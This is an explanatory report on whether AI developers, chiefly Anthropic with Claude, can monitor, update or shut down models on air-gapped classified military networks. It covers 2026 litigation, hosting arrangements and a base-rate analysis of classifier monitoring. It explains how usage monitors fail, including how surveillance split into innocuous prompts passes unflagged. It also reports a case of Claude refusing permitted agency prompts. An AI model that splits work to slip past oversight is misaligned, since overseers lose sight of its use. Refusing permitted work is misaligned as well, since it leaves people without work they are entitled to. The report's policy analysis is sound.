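# Can AI developers monitor, change or shut down their models inside classified military networks?

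## How does a commercial AI model reach a classified military network?

The United States military has used commercial large language models on classified networks since 2024. A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write, code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks on its own. In ordinary commercial use, the company that trained the model usually controls the service. Customers send requests over the internet, and the company can monitor the traffic, replace the model with a newer version or close an account. A classified network has no link to the internet, so a copy of the model is installed inside the network while the developer remains outside it.

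In 2026, a public dispute broke out over how much control the developer keeps after that. The Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) declared Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a risk to its supply chain. It argued, among other things, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. An Anthropic executive said under oath that the company could do neither. Two federal courts have since ruled, one for each side. The lawsuits have also made Claude by far the best-documented case of a commercial model in classified use.

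### What the developer hands over

Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Software running on suitable chips uses the weights to turn a prompt into a reply. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model without help from the company that trained it. Using the model does not change its weights, so a deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it.

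Some of the developer's safeguards are built into the model's weights, so they go wherever the model is installed. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. These refusals can unintentionally hinder a government customer's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

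Other safeguards are separate from the model's weights. A runtime classifier, for example, is a program that scores or blocks a model's inputs and outputs as it runs. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards of this kind, which can sometimes intervene when they detect activity the company considers harmful. The court found that the government version retains only a limited monitor, which records risk scores for prompts but cannot block anything. Because a classifier is separate from the model, someone has to install it, host it and decide who reads its output, and on a classified network that may be someone other than the developer.

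The last element is the usage policy, the contract terms on what a customer may not do with the model. By January 2026, the version for Anthropic's military partners allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" and found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

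### The network on the other side

The military grades cloud systems by Impact Level, based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Levels 4 and 5 are for unclassified data, including controlled data that needs extra protection. Level 6 is for data up to Secret, one step below Top Secret, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a news report from when Claude first reached that level. The scale does not cover Top Secret systems, which rank above Level 6.

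A classified network is air-gapped, meaning it has no network link to the outside world, so data crosses only by controlled transfer. Inside, the model runs in an enclave, a part of the network that the government controls. The air gap prevents remote connections, but a contractor's employee with a security clearance can still work on a machine inside if the government allows it.

### From the developer to the military user

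Anthropic first trains Claude, and it makes separate versions, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), these versions refuse less often when classified information comes up, and they are better with intelligence and defense documents, languages and dialects that matter to national security, and cybersecurity data. Anthropic builds in such differences before delivery, the only stage at which it says it can influence how the model behaves in military use.

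A cloud provider then supplies the computing. For Claude, this was Amazon Web Services (AWS). The integrator, the contractor that builds the model into software military staff use, was Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large defense business. Anthropic and Palantir said in a joint release on November 7, 2024, that Claude had become available inside Palantir's AI Platform through Amazon SageMaker, a managed service for running models. It was offered in a Palantir environment supported by AWS and accredited at Impact Level 6. The Defense Information Systems Agency grants that accreditation, and few companies hold it, so a developer without it has good reason to work through a partner.

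The cloud providers and the Department test each new Claude model before it goes into operational use. They run security tests, and they evaluate the model's behavior by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing the results with model baselines and human answers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations. Anthropic does respond to the Department's feedback and requests. Once the Department has approved the model, staff use it through the integrator's software. WIRED reported in *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) that they have used it to analyze data, write memos and help generate battle plans. To update Claude, Anthropic trains a new model that completely replaces the old one, rather than patching it, and the testing begins again.

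The contracts follow a similar path. Anthropic's platform partners agreed to its military usage policy, and the Department used Claude on those partners' platforms. So at least one contract separated Anthropic from the people whose conduct its restrictions were meant to limit.

### Claude's entry into classified use, 2024–2025

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic put selected Claude models on GovCloud, Amazon's service for US government workloads. The Palantir arrangement followed in November and made the Claude 3 and 3.5 models available at classification levels up to Secret. Anthropic had competition in the wider defense market. Scale AI was offering Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open Llama model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI*. But Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model to operate inside classified systems, according to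 Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*.

The Department has used Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025, about three months before Anthropic announced it to the public. At the launch in June, Anthropic wrote that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed the models. There is less evidence that they were deployed on Top Secret networks. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites one anonymous person familiar with the product, who said only that the models could operate there, though Anthropic's own wording also suggests that they were used there.

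Anthropic also needed approvals in its own name. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors, granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. This clearance lets a company support classified projects but does not itself provide access to a running model. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5, the unclassified levels. Claude had already reached the Secret level, Impact Level 6, in 2024, probably because accreditation applies to a particular environment and Claude ran inside one that Palantir already had accredited.

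On July 14, 2025, the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards made directly to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each allowing the government to spend up to $200 million. Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement", a type of contract exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, and said the work would include prototypes fine-tuned, or trained further, on the Department's data. In August, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

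Scientific American reported that the other three companies' tools were still running only on the Pentagon's unclassified systems in February 2026. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Department's break with Anthropic.

### Four powers, and the difference between ability and right

"Control" over a model covers at least four powers, and a developer can have one without the others. People on both sides of the 2026 dispute spoke of it as if it were a single thing.

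- **Observe.** The developer sees what users ask and what the model answers, or at least some record of it, such as a classifier's scores.
- **Update.** The developer changes how the model behaves after delivery, by supplying new weights or by altering the classifiers and instructions around the old ones.
- **Disable.** The developer stops a running copy from a distance. A mechanism for doing this is a kill switch.
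- **Withdraw.** The developer ends the supply and gets the existing copies out of use. This can be slow, and it normally needs the cooperation of whoever holds the copies.

A developer's technical ability to monitor, change or shut down a model depends on connections, credentials and who holds the files, while its legal right to do so depends on contracts and statutes. A company that serves a model from its own machines can cut off a customer in seconds, even if the contract forbids it. Anthropic, by contrast, had a formal right to ban mass surveillance but no technical means of stopping a user who ignored the ban.

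In its case against Anthropic, the Department conflated legal rights with technical control. It argued that the company was seeking an "operational veto" over military action by putting restrictive terms in its contracts. Contract terms do not create a veto if that means a way to stop the software. A stronger argument is that they can constrain a military operation even without a kill switch. A commander who takes contracts seriously may hold back because of a clause that nobody can enforce by technical means, and a supplier that thinks a customer has broken the terms can refuse to deliver the next model.

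### How the dispute reached a designation

Anthropic's restrictions predated the dispute over them. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the Department did not object to the terms when it began using Claude Gov. This is one party's account, but it is consistent with the court's findings that the Department granted the Top Secret clearance while the restrictions applied and identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

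The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department wanted to replace every usage restriction with a clause allowing it, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

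Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models, he argued, make too many mistakes to select and engage targets with no human involved, though he allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. His objection on surveillance was that the law permits too much. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. A clause permitting every lawful use would therefore permit this one. This was the central dispute, because the Department held that the law was the right limit and that a supplier should not add its own.

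From early December Amodei traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. In the middle of this, on January 3, 2026, American troops seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on his country. They had used Claude through Palantir, according to a Wall Street Journal report. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether this was so, and the question caused alarm at the Pentagon; Anthropic disputed that it was meant as disapproval. (It is also a small piece of evidence about the power to observe. A company that could see how the military used its model would hardly need to ask.)

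On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that required "any lawful use" language in every Department contract for AI services. This made the demand general policy for the Department's AI suppliers.

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and said other vendors would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or the Department might obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.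 He pointed out that one threat implied Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential to national security, and he offered to help the Department switch smoothly to another provider.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and other agencies that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told his Department to designate the company and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. He also required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. Anthropic replied that a designation could lawfully apply only to the use of Claude in Department of War contracts, not to contractors' other work.

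The two formal determinations are dated March 3 and rest on different statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Congress defined the risk there as an adversary's potential to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is the statute in the D.C. Circuit order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It comes from a 2018 act on federal purchasing, defines risk similarly, and could start a process that ends in exclusion across the whole government. Challenges to the two designations go to different courts, which reached different results. The court in San Francisco set aside the first designation in August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the second in September.

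### The two main witnesses

Most of what the public knows about Claude's operation on military systems comes from two men, one on each side of the litigation.

The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists a first sworn declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's Head of Public Sector, on March 9, 2026, the day Anthropic sued. It supported the company's request for an order blocking the government's actions. By March 20, the government had argued that Anthropic could cut off Claude or push harmful updates during active operations. In a filing that day, which newspapers quoted, Ramasamy answered that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff cannot log into a Department system to modify a running model. The court's August findings on deployment closely follow his account.

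Michael was the Department's negotiator. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026) describes him as an aggressive dealmaker from Uber's early years who later joined the government. His four-page memorandum, which the court dates to March 2, is the risk analysis behind the designation. In it he warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behavior during warfighting, and that the Department would be operating a black box under a hostile party's control. Anthropic first saw the document on March 19, more than two weeks after the designation.

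He also gave declarations in the lawsuits, defending the decision after it was made. In one, dated March 17, he discussed a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about a military operation, apparently the Venezuela raid. In another, dated March 24, he explained his charge that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had told the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. Anthropic denies ever seeking such a role. A later declaration, for the D.C. Circuit, lists ways the company could affect its models before and after delivery.

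Neither man is a neutral expert. Ramasamy runs the business that sells Claude to the government, and Michael was bargaining with Anthropic when he wrote his memorandum. Ramasamy is better placed to know what Anthropic's own staff can reach, and the court in the Northern District of California found his side's evidence unrebutted. It also found nothing in the government's record on what technical means would give the company a back door. Ramasamy is a weaker witness on what Palantir, Amazon or the Department can do inside the enclave, because those systems aren't Anthropic's.

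The contracts would clear up much of this, but the government and the companies have not published most of the ones for classified work. The public knows about Anthropic's terms with Palantir, and Palantir's with the Department, largely from what the parties chose to quote or describe in court.

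## What does each hosting arrangement leave in the developer's hands?

The contracts for classified work are mostly secret, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish announcements, manuals and terms for the products that bring models onto classified networks. These documents give a fair picture of what a developer can still access once its model is inside, although most describe the general product rather than a particular military installation.

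A developer's ability to monitor, change or shut down a model depends on who holds the weights, who has administrator access to the machines, how new software gets in and how data gets out. The table compares six arrangements. The air-gapped appliance takes two rows because the developer's control depends on who runs it. The entries cover technical ability, not contractual rights.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Observe | Update | Disable | Withdraw |
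|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service the developer runs itself | Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud provider's classified region | Cloud provider | No | Supplies a new version, which the provider installs | No | Only by asking the provider |
| Integrator's platform in such a region | Cloud provider or integrator | No | Supplies a new version, which others install | No | Only by asking the integrator and the military |
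| Air-gapped appliance run by the developer's staff | Developer's staff, on the customer's site | On site | On site, from portable storage | On site | On site |
| Air-gapped appliance run by the customer or a partner | Customer or partner | Only through the customer's reports | Supplies a new version, which the operator installs | No | Only if the operator deletes it |
| Weapon or other field device | Military unit | Only from logs on devices that return | Only during servicing | No | Only devices that return |
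| Openly released weights | Anyone who downloads them | No | Can publish a new version, which nobody has to use | No | No |

### A service the developer runs itself

In the ordinary commercial arrangement, the developer keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents, and its own engineers administer them. The developer can easily withdraw the model because no customer ever receives a copy.

A classified network cannot use such a service from outside, since every request would have to cross the air gap. The developer would have to run the service inside, with cleared staff. This became more plausible on June 30, 2026, when Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced AWS Secret Cloud for Industry. According to MeriTalk, it lets cleared defense contractors run their own classified workloads in the same Secret regions that the Department of War uses. A developer with a facility clearance, such as the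 one Anthropic received, could in principle administer its own model there. It would then have most of the powers it has over its commercial service, but only while the government gave its staff access. However, AWS intended the product for contractors' own work, and serving military users from it might need separate approval.

### A cloud provider's classified region

A cloud region is a group of data centers that one company runs as a single service. It can be air-gapped, meaning it works without any link to outside networks. According to AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*, the company opened its first Top Secret region in 2014, the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. AWS opened a Secret region in 2017 and is authorized to hold data there up to Impact Level 6.

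Large language models arrived much later. In May 2024, Microsoft put a model based on GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. A senior Microsoft executive called it the first major large language model to run fully separated from the internet (Fortune, 2024). AWS has offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its Top Secret cloud and planned to add more generative AI to its classified regions during 2025. On January 15, 2026, Microsoft announced that it had added OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to both its Secret and Top Secret clouds.

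These dates fit poorly with the common claim that Claude was the first large language model on classified systems and, until early 2026, the only one. This may be partly because Microsoft built its 2024 system for intelligence agencies rather than the military. A model may also be available in a region for some time before the Department approves it or anyone there uses it.

According to *Data protection*, a page from the manual for AWS's model-hosting service Bedrock, developers cannot see the logs, the prompts or the replies because they have no access to the accounts where their models are deployed. After a developer delivers its model, AWS copies the developer's software for running and training it into an account that the Bedrock team owns and operates. Each region where Bedrock is available has one such account per developer.

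AWS follows this rule in its ordinary, internet-connected regions too, so a developer that supplies a model through Bedrock has no access to the running copy even without an air gap. In a classified region, the developer has neither the account nor the network path it would need to disable the model. To update the model, it has to give AWS a new version and wait for AWS to install it.

The separation depends on AWS's policy, which can change. An older edition of the manual described a setting that let AWS share customers' data with the developers of certain models. AWS now calls this a legacy setting and shares no content under it. Some developers still require human review of how customers use their models, and AWS's own staff do the reviewing. AWS's *Data retention* lists this requirement for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and AWS keeps their prompts and replies for up to 30 days. A developer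 can therefore make monitoring a condition of supplying its model without receiving the content. The manual describes the general service, and AWS may handle reviews differently in classified regions.

Running the machines is a separate job from training the model. AWS uses US citizens working on US soil to run GovCloud, its unclassified government service. Administrators of a Secret or Top Secret region would also need clearances, but their work would not require any contact with the developer.

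Microsoft has published less about OpenAI's position. Its announcement of GPT-5.2 mentions no role for OpenAI after delivery and lists better observability and safety guardrails for classified deployments among Microsoft's next tasks. This suggests Microsoft handles the monitoring, but it doesn't rule out a private arrangement with OpenAI.

All of this assumes that the cloud provider and the developer are different companies. If Microsoft, Amazon or Google hosts a model it trained itself, the developer's employees are the administrators, and the "no" entries in the table are no longer true.

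### An integrator's platform inside a classified region

Palantir's role in supplying Claude put another company between the developer and the military user. The 2024 arrangement used SageMaker rather than Bedrock, so AWS's rule about Bedrock accounts does not establish who could access Claude there.

Better evidence comes from the litigation, in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role is limited to providing the model to the Department or to a primary defense contractor. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts or the risk scores that the government version of Claude records, even though the monitor that produces those scores is one of Anthropic's safeguards.

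The integrator has some of the power that the developer lacks. A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another is simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Getting permission takes longer because the new model must pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office on classified networks takes months.

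The integrator and the Department also decide which other software the model can use. Kahn described Claude as more like a chatbot than an agent, sitting on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places with no connection to weapons. Because these limits came from how Claude was installed, the integrator and the Department could presumably loosen them without asking Anthropic for a new model, although the usage policy would still apply.

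On March 5, 2026, the Department's Chief Information Officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. Anthropic could not remove the model itself because it lacked the access to do so.

### An air-gapped appliance on the customer's premises

A customer can also have a small cloud delivered to its own building. Google sells one called Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a system of racks that needs no link to the internet or to Google's public cloud. Google describes it in the datasheet as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". A production system needs at least four racks. Google also offers a rugged portable version with three servers for remote and field operations. Google says this version is accredited at Impact Level 5, so it is not cleared for Secret data.

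Google's *Update and patch device* sets out how an update reaches the portable version:

1. An operator downloads the update package from Google's online storage to a laptop and checks the digital signature, which would reveal tampering.
2. The operator copies the package to a USB drive and carries it to a machine inside the air gap.
3. On that machine the operator checks the signature again and unpacks the files.
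4. The operator signs in through the customer's identity system, obtains the necessary administrator roles and starts the upgrade with a single command.

The command then upgrades Google's services, the operating systems, the network switch and the storage, one after another. Google decides what goes into the package but cannot start the command from outside. No step in the procedure sends prompts or logs back to Google.

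How much control the developer keeps depends heavily on who operates the system. Google says that it or a trusted partner can manage the system, and its contract terms also cover customers who run the software themselves. Those terms, last modified on April 22, 2026, require such customers to install each new release within 30 days of being notified. Google can also end maintenance with a year's notice. Both provisions put pressure on customers to keep the software up to date, but neither gives Google a way to change the system.

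Google applies a stricter rule to its generative foundation models, which it offers on the air-gapped system only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution". The customer uses the models through a programming interface, receives no license to them and may not download any part of them. Google leaves the definition of "Google-Operated Solution" to each customer's main agreement, but the natural reading is that Google's staff run the machines. If so, a military that bought Gemini on these terms would have Google's staff administering a system that has no connection to Google.

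This is why the table has "on site" in four cells. Where Google operates the system, it monitors continuously for threats and keeps audit logs. Staff with this access could presumably also replace or stop a model. But they would be working in a government building with the government's permission, and the government could remove them. How much they could report to Google would also depend on the government.

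Google has more control over its models by contract than by technical means. It may immediately suspend a customer's use of its models if the customer breaks the security rules, for example by giving too many people access to the model files, or if Google suspects that the customer has used the output to build a similar model. At the end of an order, a government customer must delete any models it has received. The terms also incorporate Google's policy on prohibited uses "as may be updated from time to time", so Google can change the rules for a model without changing the model itself. If nobody from Google is on site, the customer has to carry out any suspension or deletion. The terms do not mention a license key that would stop the software automatically.

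Developers can also monitor use through customer reports and audits. Google's February 2024 terms required customers to report in detail on how they used the software and allowed Google to audit them. The 2026 terms no longer contain that clause, although they still refer to "Reporting Verification" provisions in the main agreement. Such reports are a weak substitute for seeing the traffic, because the customer writes them.

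A developer's control depends less on where the machine is than on whether it stays connected to the developer. Google also sells a version of Gemini that runs on hardware in the customer's building but needs constant internet access. According to Google, if the machine loses contact with the company for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines that hold the model shut down until contact returns. A developer can therefore have more control over a model in a customer's building than over a copy in another company's cloud.

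### Do allies buy disconnected systems to escape a foreign supplier?

An allied government that depends on American suppliers has a clear reason to want a system that nobody can reach from the United States. Google markets its air-gapped product to such buyers. *GDC air-gapped supportable standards* lists a NATO security standard, D48, alongside the American Impact Level 6. The list is evidence of what Google wants to sell, but it doesn't record purchases by NATO or the British or German militaries, or any buyer's reasons.

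Google says that customers usually choose an operating partner because of regulatory or sovereignty requirements, and that the first such partner was Proximus, for Belgium and Luxembourg. This supports the idea that some buyers want a local company to run the system, but Google's statement isn't specific to armed forces.

An air gap would give an ally only part of what it wanted. It prevents remote access from abroad, and using a local operator also removes the foreign administrators. But on a plain reading of Google's standard terms, an ally with a local operator could not use Gemini unless it negotiated an exception. The terms would let it upload a model from elsewhere, but it would still depend on Google for new versions of the underlying software, including security fixes.

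### A weapon or other field device

The developer would have less control over a model on a drone or a vehicle than under any of these arrangements. The military unit has the weights, its technicians are the administrators, and the device may operate for long periods without a communications link. Technicians could collect logs or install a new version when the device comes in for servicing, which explains the conditional entries in the table. The developer couldn't rely on either, because some devices never return. An enemy who captures one may also get the weights.

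The size of the largest models limits where they can be installed. To run Gemini 2.5 Flash on a customer's premises, Google requires a machine with eight Nvidia H200 processors, two terabytes of memory and six 2,800-watt power supplies. A small drone would need a much smaller model, or a radio link to a model on a server.

A device that reaches the model by radio link has no copy of the weights, and whoever runs the server keeps control. A rule that limits a model to the cloud, such as the one in OpenAI's agreement with the Department, therefore does not by itself prevent the model's output from reaching a weapon, even though it keeps the weights off the weapon.

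### Openly released weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives up all four powers. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, keep it indefinitely and train it further, including to remove its refusals. The developer can keep some legal rights through license conditions, but it has no service to cut off and no list of every copy. Scale AI built Defense Llama on a model released this way.

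The same company can use both approaches. OpenAI supplies GPT-5.2 through Microsoft's classified clouds and has also released open models called GPT OSS. These run on Bedrock in GovCloud, at the unclassified levels, as do Nvidia's Nemotron models, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of an AWS article.

If a military customer uses an open model, the developer can't take the current version away or refuse to renew it. The customer still depends on whoever runs the machines. On Bedrock, that is AWS, which could stop an open model as easily as a closed one. To depend on neither the developer nor AWS, the military would have to run the open model on its own hardware with its own administrators.

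## Can the developer see how the model is used?

Anthropic cannot see what military staff ask Claude on a classified network. It may hear about a particular use afterwards from the Department of War, Palantir or a newspaper. Anthropic lost its military business over two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and it cannot check whether the Department follows either of them.

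### What Claude Gov's monitor records

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores and cannot intervene, unlike the safeguards on Anthropic's commercial service. Anthropic cannot read the scores, so only whoever holds the log can use them. That is presumably the Department or one of its contractors, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone there reads the scores.

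Anthropic said in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that once Claude is running on a partner's platform, the company cannot operate or access any "classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". (A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity rather than its text.) The brief links this lack of visibility to "existing arrangements", so a different contract could presumably give a developer more.

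The same lack of visibility weakens some of Anthropic's own assurances. A spokesperson said that agencies were using Claude "in line with our Usage Policy", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, but the company could not confirm this on classified networks. Amodei told the Department he knew of no case where the restrictions had obstructed a military operation, but a company that cannot see operations would not know of most such cases.

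### Why the information stays inside

The rules on classified information are a larger obstacle than the air gap, which someone could get around by copying a log onto a disk and carrying it out.

Prompts on a Secret network often contain classified facts, such as the location of a target, and the model's replies repeat or summarize them. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, a summary of classified material is normally classified too. To see classified material, a person must have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning they need that specific information for a government task.

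Anthropic and some of its staff have Top Secret clearances, but a clearance only makes someone eligible to see classified information. The government still decides whether an Anthropic employee needs to read a given set of prompts. Checking whether the Department has followed a supplier's usage policy is not obviously a government task, and officials who considered the policy illegitimate would have little reason to treat it as one.

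Moving a file from a classified network to an unclassified one also requires a review. Staff generally treat anything from a Secret system as Secret until a reviewer has checked it, including for hidden content such as metadata. This is workable for a single document but would be very slow for thousands of prompts a day, each of which might contain a sensitive name. Automated filters can handle data in a fixed format more easily than free text, so the Department could release risk scores with less effort than prompts.

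Even scores alone could reveal sensitive information. If one command's use of Claude jumped at two in the morning, anyone who saw the figures might guess that an operation was about to start. The executive order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive. The Department could reduce the risk by delaying the figures or combining them across many units, but the developer would then learn less from them.

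### What can still reach the developer

Feedback is the main official way for a developer to learn how its model is used. Anthropic receives it from the Department's tests of new models, and it also learned of the refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. On a classified network, someone would first have to remove the classified details from a complaint, so Anthropic's engineers might instead receive an invented prompt that triggers the same fault.

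Bug reports are a poor way to find prohibited uses, because users complain when a model refuses or makes mistakes but don't report that it helped with something the contract forbids. Anthropic told the California court that, apart from the negotiations over its restrictions, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. That feedback is decent evidence that the model worked well, but it doesn't show what people used it for.

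The Department could also declassify summary figures, such as the number of prompts each month or the share with high risk scores. US intelligence agencies already publish yearly figures on some of their surveillance programs. A sudden rise in high scores would give Anthropic grounds to ask questions, but it would not identify a violation. The Department would also choose what to count.

Anthropic's staff could learn more by working alongside military users, which its 2025 agreement to build prototypes for the Department might have allowed. But they would see only their own projects, and if the work was classified, they could not describe it to colleagues who lacked a clearance or a need to know. Those colleagues might include the people who decide whether the company should object.

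If the company cannot see how its model is used, it depends on journalists to find out. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International described as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, and added that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

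### The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro

The dispute over the January 2026 raid in Venezuela is the best-known case of a developer trying to find out afterwards how its model was used. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that soon after the raid, an Anthropic official discussed it with a senior Palantir executive at one of the companies' regular check-ins.

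A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether Claude had been used in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. Anthropic's spokesperson denied this, saying the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Department and that its conversations with industry partners had not gone beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

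In February, the Wall Street Journal reported Claude's role in the raid, according to Pirate Wires (2026). If Semafor's timing is right, Anthropic had raised the raid with Palantir before that report. Emil Michael, the Department's negotiator, later said on the All-In podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether its AI was used. Fortune (2026) reported that the Department's dependence on Anthropic had shocked officials.

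These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A question at a regular check-in could be described as a routine discussion, even if the person from Palantir heard disapproval in it. A question about whether Claude was used in a raid is harder to describe as "strictly technical", unless the Anthropic official wanted to know how well Claude had performed.

The California court could not settle this either. It considered what appears to be the same episode, though it did not name the operation or the software vendor. The court found nothing in the administrative record showing whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, about morality or law, or about something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. No one disputed that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection.

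In his memorandum, Michael called the use "clearly permitted" under the contract with the Department's prime contractor. So Anthropic would probably have found no violation even if it had been able to read every prompt. Yet in the same memorandum he treated the question as a sign of hostility that made Anthropic a greater risk.

A company that cannot see how the military uses its model has to ask the military, or a contractor that wants to keep the military's business. Palantir, for example, could decline to answer, and might have to if the details were classified. After what happened to Anthropic, a cautious developer may decide not to ask. Any answer it did get would come too late to affect the operation it asked about.

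### What could a monitor establish?

If the Department let someone check Claude's use for violations, false alarms would outnumber real cases even with a good detector, as they do in any search for rare events.

Here is a hypothetical example, with invented numbers. Military staff send 10,000 prompts, of which one is prohibited. A classifier catches 95% of prohibited prompts and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones. On average, it would sort them like this:

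| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Permitted | 99.99 | 9,899.01 | 9,999 |
| All prompts | 100.94 | 9,899.06 | 10,000 |

The classifier raises about 100 false alarms for the one real case, so the chance that a flagged prompt is prohibited is 0.95 / 100.94, or about 0.9%. An alarm is a reason to read the prompt, but it is very weak evidence of a breach.

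Reducing the false-alarm rate matters far more than catching every prohibited prompt, which would hardly help because the 100 false alarms would remain. At a rate of 0.1%, there would be about 10 false alarms for each real case. The rate would have to fall to roughly 1 in 10,500 for a flagged prompt to be as likely as not to be a real violation. The usual way to reduce false alarms is to flag only the highest-scoring prompts, which also misses more real cases.

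The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common violations are. If 100 of the 10,000 prompts were prohibited, the same classifier would flag about 95 of them and 99 permitted ones, so nearly half of its flags would be correct. But nobody knows in advance how many prompts are prohibited, and the monitoring is meant to find that out.

Someone has to read the flagged prompts, and on a classified network that person must have a clearance and a need to know. At a million prompts a day, the rates in the example would produce about 10,000 flagged prompts. Reading them at two minutes each would take more than 40 people working eight-hour days. The same calculation would apply to OpenAI, which has claimed that it can verify the limits in its own agreement and has said that cleared company staff will be involved.

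The real error rates might well be higher than these. Ordinary military prompts are about weapons, targets and foreign agents, so a classifier developed on civilian traffic could flag many of them. Measuring the error rates would require reading a sample of prompts and comparing each with its score. Anthropic has access to neither the prompts nor the scores, so it cannot use military traffic to check how well its monitor works.

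### Why a single prompt may not reveal mass surveillance

The example makes a generous assumption, which is that a careful reader can recognize a prohibited prompt. For mass surveillance this is often untrue.

An analyst might ask Claude to summarize one person's movements over a month from a table of phone locations. This could be part of a lawful investigation of a foreign spy. If a program sends the same request for each of 200,000 Americans, it is mass surveillance, but each prompt looks just like the analyst's. The two cases differ in the number of people, their nationality, the source of the data and the legal authority for using it, and the prompt may contain none of these. An integrator's software could also divide the work into steps that would not look suspicious, such as matching addresses or removing duplicate records.

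The government would not need to collect new data. In a filing that supports Anthropic, ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties groups, describe the wide range of data that the Department and other agencies already collect and warn about the dangers of applying AI tools to it. The analysis might be the only prohibited step, and it would appear in the monitor's log as a long series of low-scoring prompts.

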